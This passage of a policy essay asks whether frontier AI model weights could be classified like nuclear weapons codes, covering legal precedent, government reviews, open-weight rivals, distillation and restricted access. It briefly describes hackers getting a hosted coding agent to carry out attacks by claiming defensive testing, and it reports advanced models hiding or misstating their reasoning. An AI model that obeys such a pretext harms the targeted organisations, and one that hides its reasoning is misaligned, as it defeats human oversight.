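Even if a developer filtered the training text perfectly, someone could still give the model the missing material in a question. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A further safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of text about dangerous subjects, made this approach harder. But no defence they tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

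One argument is that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is persuasive for a single fact in an abstract, but less so for a novice with a hundred technical papers, who might not understand any of them without help. For nuclear secrets, the important passages are not on the public internet, so a search tool would mostly return published physics.

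The other route is inference, since a model that has learned physics, mathematics and programming may be able to derive results that were not in its training documents. The filtering experiments provide little evidence about this, because the models were too small to do much original reasoning. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but they measured effectiveness by the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. The filtered models also became better at medical text as they grew, only more slowly. US agencies have credited frontier models with solving open problems in mathematics, which would mean that models have already gone beyond their training text in at least one field.

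How much a model could infer about weapons depends on what information it lacks. A capable model would be roughly like a talented physicist without a security clearance. It could work through the unclassified science very fast, but it would have no measurements from nuclear tests to check a design against.

Some danger still remains because, as the 1997 classification panel pointed out, an outsider needs only one of the possible routes to a device. A model that helped someone explore those routes quickly could be dangerous even if it never produced an American design. If it did produce a correct one, the answer would be born secret on the government's reading, so even perfect filtering could not guarantee that a model's answers contained no classified information.

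### A separate copy for secret work

Even if a developer cannot remove dangerous knowledge from a commercial model, the government can try to keep secret knowledge out of it. Agencies that want an AI model to work with secret documents can store them in a separate library. When a user asks a question, the system finds the relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the question. Fortune (April 2026) described companies that sell secure versions of this arrangement to the US government, in which a commercial model processes sensitive information that is stored separately. This is the closest AI equivalent to a general solver whose input decks are kept in a safe. The documents do not change the model's weights, so deleting one from the library ends the model's access to it.

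In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train models on classified data. Until then, models could read such data but not learn from it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which names OpenAI and xAI as examples of the companies involved. The results would be separate, classified copies of the models, trained further on secret data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes them as versions specifically for military use. The training data might include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

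According to *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, a report reposted by beSpacific, the training would take place in a data centre accredited for secret government projects, where the company's model and the data would be housed together. The Department of Defense would still own the data. Company staff with the right clearance might see it in rare cases.

A contract could give either the government or the company ownership of weights trained on classified data. Owning the data does not settle the question, because most of the numbers in a classified variant would come from the company's commercial training, and the secret data would have shifted them slightly. Ownership of the weights may not matter much for secrecy, since the government claims ownership of classified information wherever it is, and a company that owned the file still could not take it out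 of the building. It would matter more if the government wanted to move the variant to another contractor, or if the company wanted to stop supporting it.

A shortage of chips could slow any such programme. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that US national security agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's advanced Grace Blackwell chips. The agencies could do some of the work on unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets. Using those networks to train on classified data would defeat the purpose of the accredited data centre.

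Training on secrets also creates a problem among authorised users, because each may see only the secrets their work requires. If a variant had learned from several programmes, an analyst on one could draw out details of another, perhaps without meaning to. If the documents are kept in a library instead, software can prevent this by checking the user's permissions before releasing a document to the model. Once a model has learned from the documents, the software can check only the answer, and reviewers of commercial models already fail at recognising secrets in answers.

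The government could restrict each variant to people cleared for everything in it, but then fewer people could use it and much of the money spent on it would be wasted. It could train a variant for each programme, but that would multiply the cost. Removable modules might eventually let one model serve several groups, with each module switched on only for people entitled to it. Roland and colleagues have demonstrated this with public data and models of up to five billion weights.

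Within these limits, a classified variant of an AI model could be protected the way weapons codes are. Officials would know where that copy's knowledge came from, so they could treat the whole file as secret without finding the secrets in it, keep it in a secure building and admit only people with clearances. Because the whole file would be locked up, it would matter much less that nobody can read the weights or separate what is in them.

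The arrangement works only if secrets never pass back to the commercial side. Fortune notes that when someone gives sensitive documents to an ordinary commercial model, the company may use them in later training. A government contract would forbid this, but people can break rules, as Lee did with his downloads. Because a classified variant's answers are ordinary text, a cleared engineer could also remember a useful one and later type it into a commercial model without copying any file.

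Creating the variant does not change the commercial original, which keeps whatever it learned or can infer from open sources. The original's knowledge of physics and programming is much of what would make the variant useful. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) proposes adding private parts to a shared model and running them only for authorised users. It warns that the shared part may already have a similar ability, so refusing someone the private part proves only that the private part did not run. Likewise, an agency that keeps the public away from a classified variant protects the secrets it added, but does not establish that the model on public sale lacks weapons knowledge. A foreign government that stole the original's weights could also train its own variant on its own secrets.

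## Private firms as makers of a controlled technology

The government can restrict access to a classified variant of a model because it supplies the secrets and controls the building, but a company owns the commercial original. The critics' third claim starts from that private ownership. Taxpayers fund weapons codes, government-owned laboratories write them, and the government is the only customer. By contrast, investors fund a frontier model, and the developer owns the weights and sells use of the model to anyone who will pay.

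Private employers are common in weapons work. The government owns the three weapons laboratories and hires contractors to run them. The University of California ran Los Alamos when Wen Ho Lee worked there, so Lee was a university employee. A company formed by the university, Texas A&M and the research organisation Battelle has run the laboratory since 2018. Companies can also keep Restricted Data on their own premises. The Department of Energy issues access permits to firms that need the data for civilian work such as enriching uranium. A permit holder must store the data as federal rules require and show it only to people with clearances.

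Both arrangements depend on consent, because the contractor bids for the work and the firm applies for the permit. An AI company that trained a model on public text with its investors' money has done neither. To classify its weights, the government would have to impose secrecy on something it neither paid for nor supplied.

The US government generally can't classify ordinary national security secrets that a private firm develops on its own, because the 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. In 2001 the Department of Energy used the Act to classify parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed privately. This appears to be the only publicly known case of its kind.

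Supporters of the precedent can usefully cite the Silex case. A firm can sell enriched uranium while keeping its process secret, much as an AI company can sell answers while keeping its weights secret. But a model's answer could itself contain a secret, while a buyer learns nothing about the process from the uranium.

### The *Progressive* case

A court has directly considered the born-secret doctrine only once, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). In 1979 *The Progressive* planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, who had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and put together what he learned. The government asked a federal district court in Wisconsin to block publication. Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, recount in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government accepted that the science was in the public domain but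 argued that the danger lay in explaining concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

US courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, newspapers won the right to print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under a test from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Judge Robert Warren decided that a magazine article explaining the hydrogen bomb met that test, and ordered the magazine not to print it.

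About six months later another newspaper published a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it. The case shows that one judge was willing to apply the doctrine to a private writer using public sources, and that such an order achieves little once someone else has the information and is willing to publish it.

The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson think Judge Warren inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" largely from the danger of the information. If other judges did the same, a company that had publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models would find it hard to deny that it had reason to believe. Developers would then have a reason, under the Act, to say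 less about their test results.

### Whether a whole model could be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's answer may well be Restricted Data if it explains how to build a nuclear bomb, even if the model assembled the answer from public sources, as Morland did. They are more tentative about weights. If a company publishes a model and anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets from it, the model might be born secret from the moment it learned them, or "perhaps just those weights" that hold them. If the company keeps the weights private and filters the answers effectively, it might be that only the answers are born secret.

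This is hard to apply to actual models, since officials could single out the nuclear weights only in an experimental model with removable parts. The distinction between open and closed models is also doubtful. Lee's files were already Restricted Data on the secure computers, before he moved anything. Similarly, if a published file of weights contains a weapon design, so does a locked copy, and the company's engineers can run that copy without the filters. A model's openness matters more to whether the company has illegally communicated a secret than to whether the file contains one.

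Another reading is that the weights contain only an ability, and that an answer becomes secret when the model writes it. The government doesn't classify physicists who could work out a design, and its guidance lets a public program stay public even if it is useful for weapon design. This reading seems to fit the Act best, since the Act covers "data" about weapons and doesn't mention skill in physics. It is less convincing if a model has memorised a leaked design, because the weights then store the design in a form that nobody can read directly, as an encrypted document does.

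A single memorised secret could therefore bring a whole file of weights under the Act. The developer would need the government's permission to keep its own product, and engineers who handled the file would need clearances. If the company had already published the weights, everyone who had downloaded them would hold Restricted Data, including people abroad against whom the government could not realistically enforce the Act. Officials could declassify the secret if they judged that this posed no undue risk, but doing so would confirm that the model's answer was right.

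A government worried about hacking or biological weapons would still need a new law, and the law would have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

### What the First Amendment protects

Mark and Scher call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent for such a law, but they would classify AI research. For models, they discuss a separate licensing system under which a developer would need approval to train a model, publish its weights or sell access. Both work for organisations concerned with dangerous AI and call these policies sound, so the legal obstacles they identify deserve particular attention.

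Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, but not the weights. Their main authority is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein, an academic, challenged the export rules on his encryption program, Snuffle, which he had published as a paper and as source code. A federal appeals court agreed that his source code was expressive, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Mark and Scher read the decision as not protecting object code, the version that only a machine reads. The decision is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

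Training algorithms resemble Snuffle, since people write them in readable languages, teach them in graduate courses and argue about them. Weights are more like object code, because engineers do not discuss a model one number at a time and the numbers serve as instructions for a machine. Rozenshtein's *Lawfare* article *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) likewise argues that weights work mainly as machine-readable instructions.

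The first difference between weights and weapons codes, that nobody can read the knowledge in a file of weights, supports this argument. It makes weights hard to classify but easier to restrict, because restricting a file that communicates nothing to a human reader does not directly restrict anyone's speech. Weapons source code is readable, so it has a stronger claim to be speech. Even so, in 2008 an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software failed to have the charges dismissed on the ground that code is speech.

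Other lawyers expect more protection. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a model's outputs because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source. He adds that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. An essay in Lawfare calls language models "pure speech", which would require courts to apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It doubts that a chatbot's opinion about the Beatles is a message from one person to another, but accepts that some AI laws could still violate the First Amendment.

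Barthold's argument is strongest for ordinary answers on politics or history. It is weaker for a company that wants to publish weights, since readers can get a model's ideas through hosted access. But if publication is the only way to reach people the company refuses to serve, or to let researchers examine the model, banning publication also restricts what those people and researchers can learn.

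Classifying research would face the greatest difficulty, because it would stop scientists from publishing their own work. Mark and Scher think the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test of irreparable damage to the nation, and they wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated destruction of that kind. The cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is stronger evidence of danger than anything available then, but one company's breach falls far short of that test.

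Licensing would be easier to defend. Even if courts treated it as a restraint on speech, they could accept a system with clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building such protections into any licensing system while the status of weights remains unclear. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld limits on teaching designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this ruling would help a government that restricts a model because of what it might enable later.

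### What Congress would have to provide

An agency can't set up either system without authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required that authorisation to be clear before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress must explicitly give an agency power over publishing weights, selling access or classifying research. They doubt that the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its AI order, could provide this power, because it is meant to secure supplies for defence.

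Congress would also have to let the agency work quickly. Ordinarily, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review a major draft rule, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. That makes 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer comments. If the agency wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies, it needs further approval, and the steps that Mark and Scher list take 208 days before the budget office begins a 60-day review. They want Congress to write exemptions into the law, although an agency might be able to skip some steps by showing that a rule concerns military matters or an emergency.

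The Atomic Energy Act let officials act quickly because its definition of secret information applies automatically, so nobody has to write a new rule for each discovery. A similar definition for AI would need a subject as recognisable as the design of atomic weapons. "Dangerous AI research" is much vaguer, and a mathematician improving a training algorithm might not know whether she had created a secret. Congress could instead define the category by what a model does on a test, but developers can't run the test until the model exists.

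### Whether the government would owe compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. If officials seized a model's weights for their own use, the company would have a strong claim to compensation. Classification would more likely leave the company with the weights but forbid it to publish or sell them. Courts judge such restrictions case by case under *Penn Central* (1978), considering the owner's economic loss, what investors could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action.

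In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property that the government must pay for if it takes them, and secret weights would probably qualify. But the court also held that Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted when the law already allowed officials to disclose it. A company that trained a model before a secrecy law passed would therefore have a better claim to compensation than one that trained afterwards. In either case the government would argue that nobody has a right to sell something dangerous. Mark and Scher advise regulators to state exactly what entitlement a developer has and when it begins, though they are discussing fair procedure rather than compensation.

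Congress can also promise compensation in advance. The Atomic Energy Act revoked existing patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons and provided compensation for their owners. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets an inventor claim compensation when the government orders a patent application kept secret. No court has decided what the government would owe for a set of weights.

### The government's levers in 2026

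In 2026 the administration relied on a voluntary programme and on measures against particular companies, without waiting for a new law. President Trump ordered a classified cyber test for AI models on 2 June. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that if a developer submits a model and it qualifies as a "covered frontier model" under the test, the government gets access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. The government also helps choose those partners, and the order sets no criteria for the choice. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one early draft would have made the review compulsory.

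On 5 June a national security memorandum, NSPM 11, directed agencies to speed up their use of AI. It promised "technical overmatch" against adversaries (quoted in Forrest 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). The government was therefore reviewing models from companies whose products it also wanted to buy. It is both reviewer and customer at the weapons laboratories too, but there it pays for the work and does not compete with other customers.

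The programme soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export law against two of Anthropic's models, and the company took them offline for 19 days. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Defense Department had separately labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved in June.

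The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, came to the same conclusion in June. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" made through interventions in particular companies. The agreement between left and right is significant, but it rests on a few episodes, and nobody outside the talks knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

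Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The programme may also be harder to challenge in court because it is voluntary. A company that has agreed to a request has not been refused anything it could appeal.

Officials reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, a *Lawfare* article, that it was still unpublished. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating company may share its model with foreign governments.

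In this respect the review is more secretive than the control of weapons codes. Anyone can read the legal definition of Restricted Data and the presumptions that officials apply to it, even though many of the detailed guides are secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a similar division between public and secret rules for AI. The government would publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it once published key lengths for encryption, and keep only its test methods secret. Published thresholds would also provide the clear standards that courts look for in a licensing system. They might help a developer keep a model just below the threshold, but without them honest developers have to guess whether their models will trigger a review.

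### Rivals at home and abroad

Even a well-designed American system would bind only companies within American reach. The United States has no monopoly on weapons codes either. Mark and Scher count nine states with nuclear weapons, and several of them run their own simulation programmes. But each keeps its codes secret for its own reasons, so no foreign laboratory undermines American secrecy by posting a rival code online.

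Woodward and Rogoyski write that the most capable models come from a few firms in the United States and China, and that the two countries together control about 90% of AI computing power. That concentration would make an agreement easier to negotiate than one among the nine nuclear-armed states. But some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which gives everyone else a substitute for whatever the United States withholds.

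Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, is the clearest measure of how good that substitute was. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, so few people could run it on their own hardware. The British and American testing institutes published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the full weights. They tested it on browser flaws and on attacking a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

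| Simulated network attack | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. However, the average number of steps also differs substantially, and one complete attack is enough to prove that an open-weight model can carry out the whole sequence against a weakly defended network. K3's safeguards did not prevent the attempts. On the browser test, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model.

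Estimates of the lag are fairly consistent. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* says that even sceptical observers rated K3 about level with the best public models of early 2026. That suggests a lag of roughly half a year, and the UK institute's estimate for cyber skills is four to seven months. Both figures are based on models that outsiders could test, so the lag behind a company's unreleased models could be longer.

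A lead of four to seven months over open-weight models leaves government little time to act. A 30-day review uses up between a seventh and a quarter of it. An agency that needed 210 to 240 days to issue a rule about a new model would probably finish after an open-weight model had caught up.

American secrecy can still help during those months. In April Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found flaws in every major operating system and browser. Forrest recounts that the company first gave the model to selected organisations, many of them responsible for critical infrastructure, so they could look for weaknesses. If defenders repair the flaws before an equally capable model becomes openly available, the delay has a lasting benefit. The delay helps less against dangers that can't be fixed quickly, such as many biological threats.

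Keeping the weights secret also denies attackers the most capable models, as long as the developer controls who uses them, which hasn't always happened. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations. The group didn't need the weights because it used Anthropic's hosted coding agent. The hackers told the model that it was doing defensive testing, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

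According to Just Security, export controls may delay other countries but can no longer determine which one leads in AI. That seems right for general AI ability, which a foreign developer can reproduce with enough chips and talent, but not for measurements from American nuclear tests. The government can keep protecting those measurements whatever Moonshot publishes, without classifying a commercial model.

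## Broad use, small user groups and where the value lies

Nuclear test measurements, and the codes that use them, keep their value even when only a few people may see them. The critics' fourth claim is that a frontier model differs because its value comes from very wide use. If they are right, restricting a model to a small group of cleared users would protect it but destroy most of its value.

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in a test in 1992. Warheads age in storage, and every year the directors of the weapons laboratories must tell the government whether the stockpile would still work. They rely heavily on simulation, so the main value of a weapons code today is the confidence it gives in their assessment. That confidence grows a lot when a second laboratory checks the first one's calculations, but it would hardly grow if 50,000 people ran the code instead of 500.

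Keeping the codes secret still has drawbacks, since independent physicists cannot check them for mistakes and foreign governments have to take American confidence partly on trust. But few people want to run a weapons code. Where demand is wider, as for the particle program MCNP, Los Alamos lets thousands of outsiders use the software.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Some of the best public figures on a frontier developer come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law required before the company sold shares in November 2026. The prospectus became public on 26 October, the company amended it on 2 and 10 November, and trading began on 19 November. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for the contents of a prospectus, but investors can sue over false statements.

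US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, so those figures are the most reliable. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and it made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025.

The 2026 accounts are unaudited. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the nine months to September. The net loss was $104 billion, most of it an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through loans that investors could exchange for shares, and its obligation to them grew as the company became more valuable. The operating result is a better guide to the business. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in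 the third, when the company rented extra computing power at short notice.

By its own count, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from more than 950 a year earlier. They include over half of the Fortune 500, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). Most of these customers are organisations, which means many more than 11,900 people use the models.

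Press reports from before the filings were partly right. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, close to the $16.96 billion in the amended accounts. Bloomberg also gave an "adjusted" operating margin of 11%, which leaves out some costs, whereas the accounts show a loss of about 3%. Unnamed investors had valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, close to its value at the offering price.

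These figures only partly support the critics' claim, because the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of the revenue over the nine months, or roughly $8.3 billion, although none reached 10%. Anthropic also reported that a typical group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so much of its growth has come from heavier use by customers it already had. If a government let Anthropic sell only to a few hundred vetted organisations, the company might keep a large share of its revenue.

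However, revenue is an incomplete measure of value. People who use a free version pay nothing, and a small firm may save far more with a model than it pays. If a large customer has built the model into a product with millions of users, restricting access to a few hundred organisations would still affect those users.

Anthropic has also made commitments that assume wide sales. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, almost all for computing. About $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* quotes Amodei's warning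 that if he misjudged growth by a year, "then you go bankrupt". Restricting Claude to cleared users would remove most of the sales and leave many of the bills. A weapons laboratory never planned to pay for its codes by selling them, so it does not face this problem.

### An illustrative cost per user

A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows why developers want many users. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop. If 5,000 cleared users share the cost equally, each one's share is

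$5 billion ÷ 5,000 = $1 million

If a billion people share it, each one's share is

$5 billion ÷ 1 billion = $5

This leaves out the cost of running the model, which grows with use. If F is the development cost, n the number of users and c the yearly running cost for each of them, the cost per user in the first year is

F ÷ n + c

Suppose c, the cost of running the model for each user, is $20. With a billion users, the total cost is $25 per user, and the $20 billion spent on running the model is four times what it cost to develop. With 5,000 users, the running cost hardly matters, since it adds $20 to a development cost of $1 million per user.

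At Anthropic, running costs are lower relative to development than in this version of the example. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates from the prospectus that computing for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion. Most of Anthropic's computing bill would therefore remain if it had far fewer customers, as the simple calculation assumes. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, or 66 cents after marketing and fees to its sales partners as well. Serving costs were low relative to development partly because Anthropic did not have enough computing power to meet demand, so it might have spent more on serving if it could.

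The calculation also assumes that the users have to pay. Congress pays for weapons codes because it wants a reliable stockpile. If it valued an AI model as highly, it could spend $5 billion on one for 5,000 people, or $1 million per person, as a defence expense. But that would not replace Anthropic's business. At the third-quarter rate, the company's sales would come to about $68 billion a year, and it has to keep training new models.

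Cost per user also doesn't measure benefit. One cleared analyst who uses a model to stop an attack on a power grid might do more good than a million people who use it to write emails. A few users can also benefit many people who never use the model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can read the proof without access to the model.

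### Value from use inside the company

A developer can also profit from a model by using it to build the next one, without selling access to it. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of Anthropic's business plan. He says the company told investors that it intends to use AI to improve AI, which he calls "closing the loop", and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Rijo quotes a newer warning from the amended prospectus that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

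A company selling shares has a reason to describe its technology as powerful. But Anthropic also has some reason not to exaggerate, because meeting that definition would bring extra safety rules into force at the company. The value of internal use is uncertain because the $5.93 billion estimate combines it with training and research.

In this role a frontier model is much more like a weapons code, because a few thousand employees can get the benefit and their employer has strong reasons to keep outsiders away. However, the company still needs income to pay for its computers. A model that only employees use has to generate that income through another product or a buyer such as the government. Internal value could therefore justify keeping a particular model secret for a time, but it is a weaker reason to think that a company could survive without any public sales.

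### Secret weights and public answers

A model's weights can stay secret even if the model needs millions of users. Anthropic earned its $33 billion while selling hosted access and keeping the weights to itself. Its customers needed answers, and very few of them would have known how to use the weights, a file of several terabytes.

Wide use does rule out keeping a model's answers secret. If a company sells a model to the public, people without clearances will read its answers, copy them into reports and send them abroad, so no need-to-know rule can apply. The company can have the model refuse certain questions, but it must treat every answer that gets past its filters as public.

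Officials do not need to separate a weapons code from its results, because they keep both secret and the same small group handles both. The critics are right that this arrangement cannot work for a commercial model, but a government could keep only the weights secret and still allow sales of the model's answers. Whether it could do so under the nuclear rules depends on how much the answers reveal about the model and how many people have to handle the weights.

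### How distillation weakens the separation

Anyone who can buy answers can use them as training text for another model. This is the form of distillation that developers fear, as opposed to its use in removing hidden knowledge. A rival starts with a model of its own, called the student, sends a large number of questions to the hosted model, called the teacher, and trains the student to predict the teacher's answers. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the student's loss is

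L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability that the student gave to each token the teacher actually wrote. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, applied to text that another model produced. If the student's owner could also see the probability p(v) that the teacher gave to every possible next token v, the student could learn from the full set:

L = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) ÷ q(v))

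In distillation, a student model would learn more from each answer if the training data also included the alternatives the teacher model nearly produced. A developer can make distillation less efficient by returning only the text and summarising the model's reasoning instead of showing all of it.

The answers are cheap compared with a training run. For example, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or two billion tokens in total, would cost $50,000 at $25 per million tokens. The total cost would be higher, because the student's owner would also need chips, a reasonable model to start with and good questions.

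Distillation does not reproduce the teacher's weights, and it transfers some things better than others. In the experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues, the hidden Korean did not pass to the fresh model. This suggests that a weapon design memorised by a hosted model would not reach a student if it never appeared in an answer. Skill in physics and programming would reach the student, because customers pay for answers that display it. Hosted access therefore protects a specific secret better than a general ability. A student that acquires enough ability may also derive some of what the teacher's filters withheld, and its owner decides whether to give it filters.

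To detect distillation, a developer can look for customers who ask questions in bulk, but a determined rival can spread the questions over many accounts. Noticing the pattern requires keeping records of what customers ask, which some customers dislike. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems with Anthropic's Fable model during a quarter of slower growth. Checking 150 known organisations is easier than checking millions of individuals, so limiting access to a small group is the best defence against distillation, but it gives up most of the market.

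### Who else handles the weights

Serving millions of people also requires putting the weights on many computers. A chip can calculate with weights only once they are in its memory, so every data centre that serves a model needs a copy, at least while the model is running. By contrast, the complete collection of weapons codes existed on two computer systems before Lee made his tapes.

Anthropic does not own most of the computers it uses. Tom's Hardware lists agreements for computing capacity with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, some of which had yet to begin. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their cloud services. According to Hindustan Times, those sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. All three make or sell competing models. In its prospectus, Anthropic described the cloud companies as "investors,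 customers, distribution partners and competitors".

Renting computers from a cloud company does not necessarily let the company's staff read the weights. A developer can encrypt the weights and have the chips decrypt them only in a protected area that the cloud company cannot easily inspect. This shifts some of the trust from the cloud company to the chip's designer. The developer's own engineers remain a risk, since some of them have to load the weights, repair faults and install new versions.

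If the government classified those weights as Restricted Data, each data centre that ran the model would need official approval, and every engineer with access to the weights would need a clearance. The Pentagon plans to meet such conditions for classified variants in an accredited data centre, but a public service would have to meet them in many more buildings and on machines that several competing companies operate. That might be possible, but it would be slow and very expensive. Wide use is therefore a better argument against applying the nuclear rules for handling secrets than against keeping weights secret at all.

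### The return of small user groups

Developers have begun to limit who may use their most dangerous models. In April 2026 Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search for software flaws, under Project Glasswing. Forrest writes that the group grew from 20 members to 150, including banks and software and communications companies.

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors. Claude Mythos 5 went to at least some of the Glasswing members, and the company announced access for about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which had extra protections. If a customer asked Fable something it was not supposed to answer, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, normally answered instead. The US order stopped this arrangement after three days, but Anthropic later returned to it. On 9 November the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos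 5.2, which Observer describes as variants of the same underlying model. Organisations can get Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research.

OpenAI has divided its users in a similar way. In September 2026 it said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, while the version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests.

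These cases weaken the critics' claim because they show that companies will accept somewhat narrower use when they think an ability is dangerous enough. But the user groups are not very small. A single bank in Project Glasswing might have more security staff than the 782 people who supported the simulation programme at all three weapons laboratories. Most of Mythos's abilities were also restricted only briefly. A public version followed about two months after Anthropic announced the preview, whereas officials do not plan a public version of a weapons code.

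With Fable and Mythos, Anthropic seems mainly to restrict what different customers may ask of one underlying model. A government could do the same without classifying the weights, but it would have to trust the safeguards on the public version. Forrest cites news reports that a company and the federal government had found a way around some of the safeguards on the June models.

Some models may never reach the public in any form. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an investigation Axios published on 24 November, is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources also said the most advanced models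 sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

Anonymous employees may not be typical of their colleagues, and outsiders cannot test the models they describe. But public statements support part of their account. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports that Anthropic disclosed that security concerns had delayed its training of a powerful new model. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

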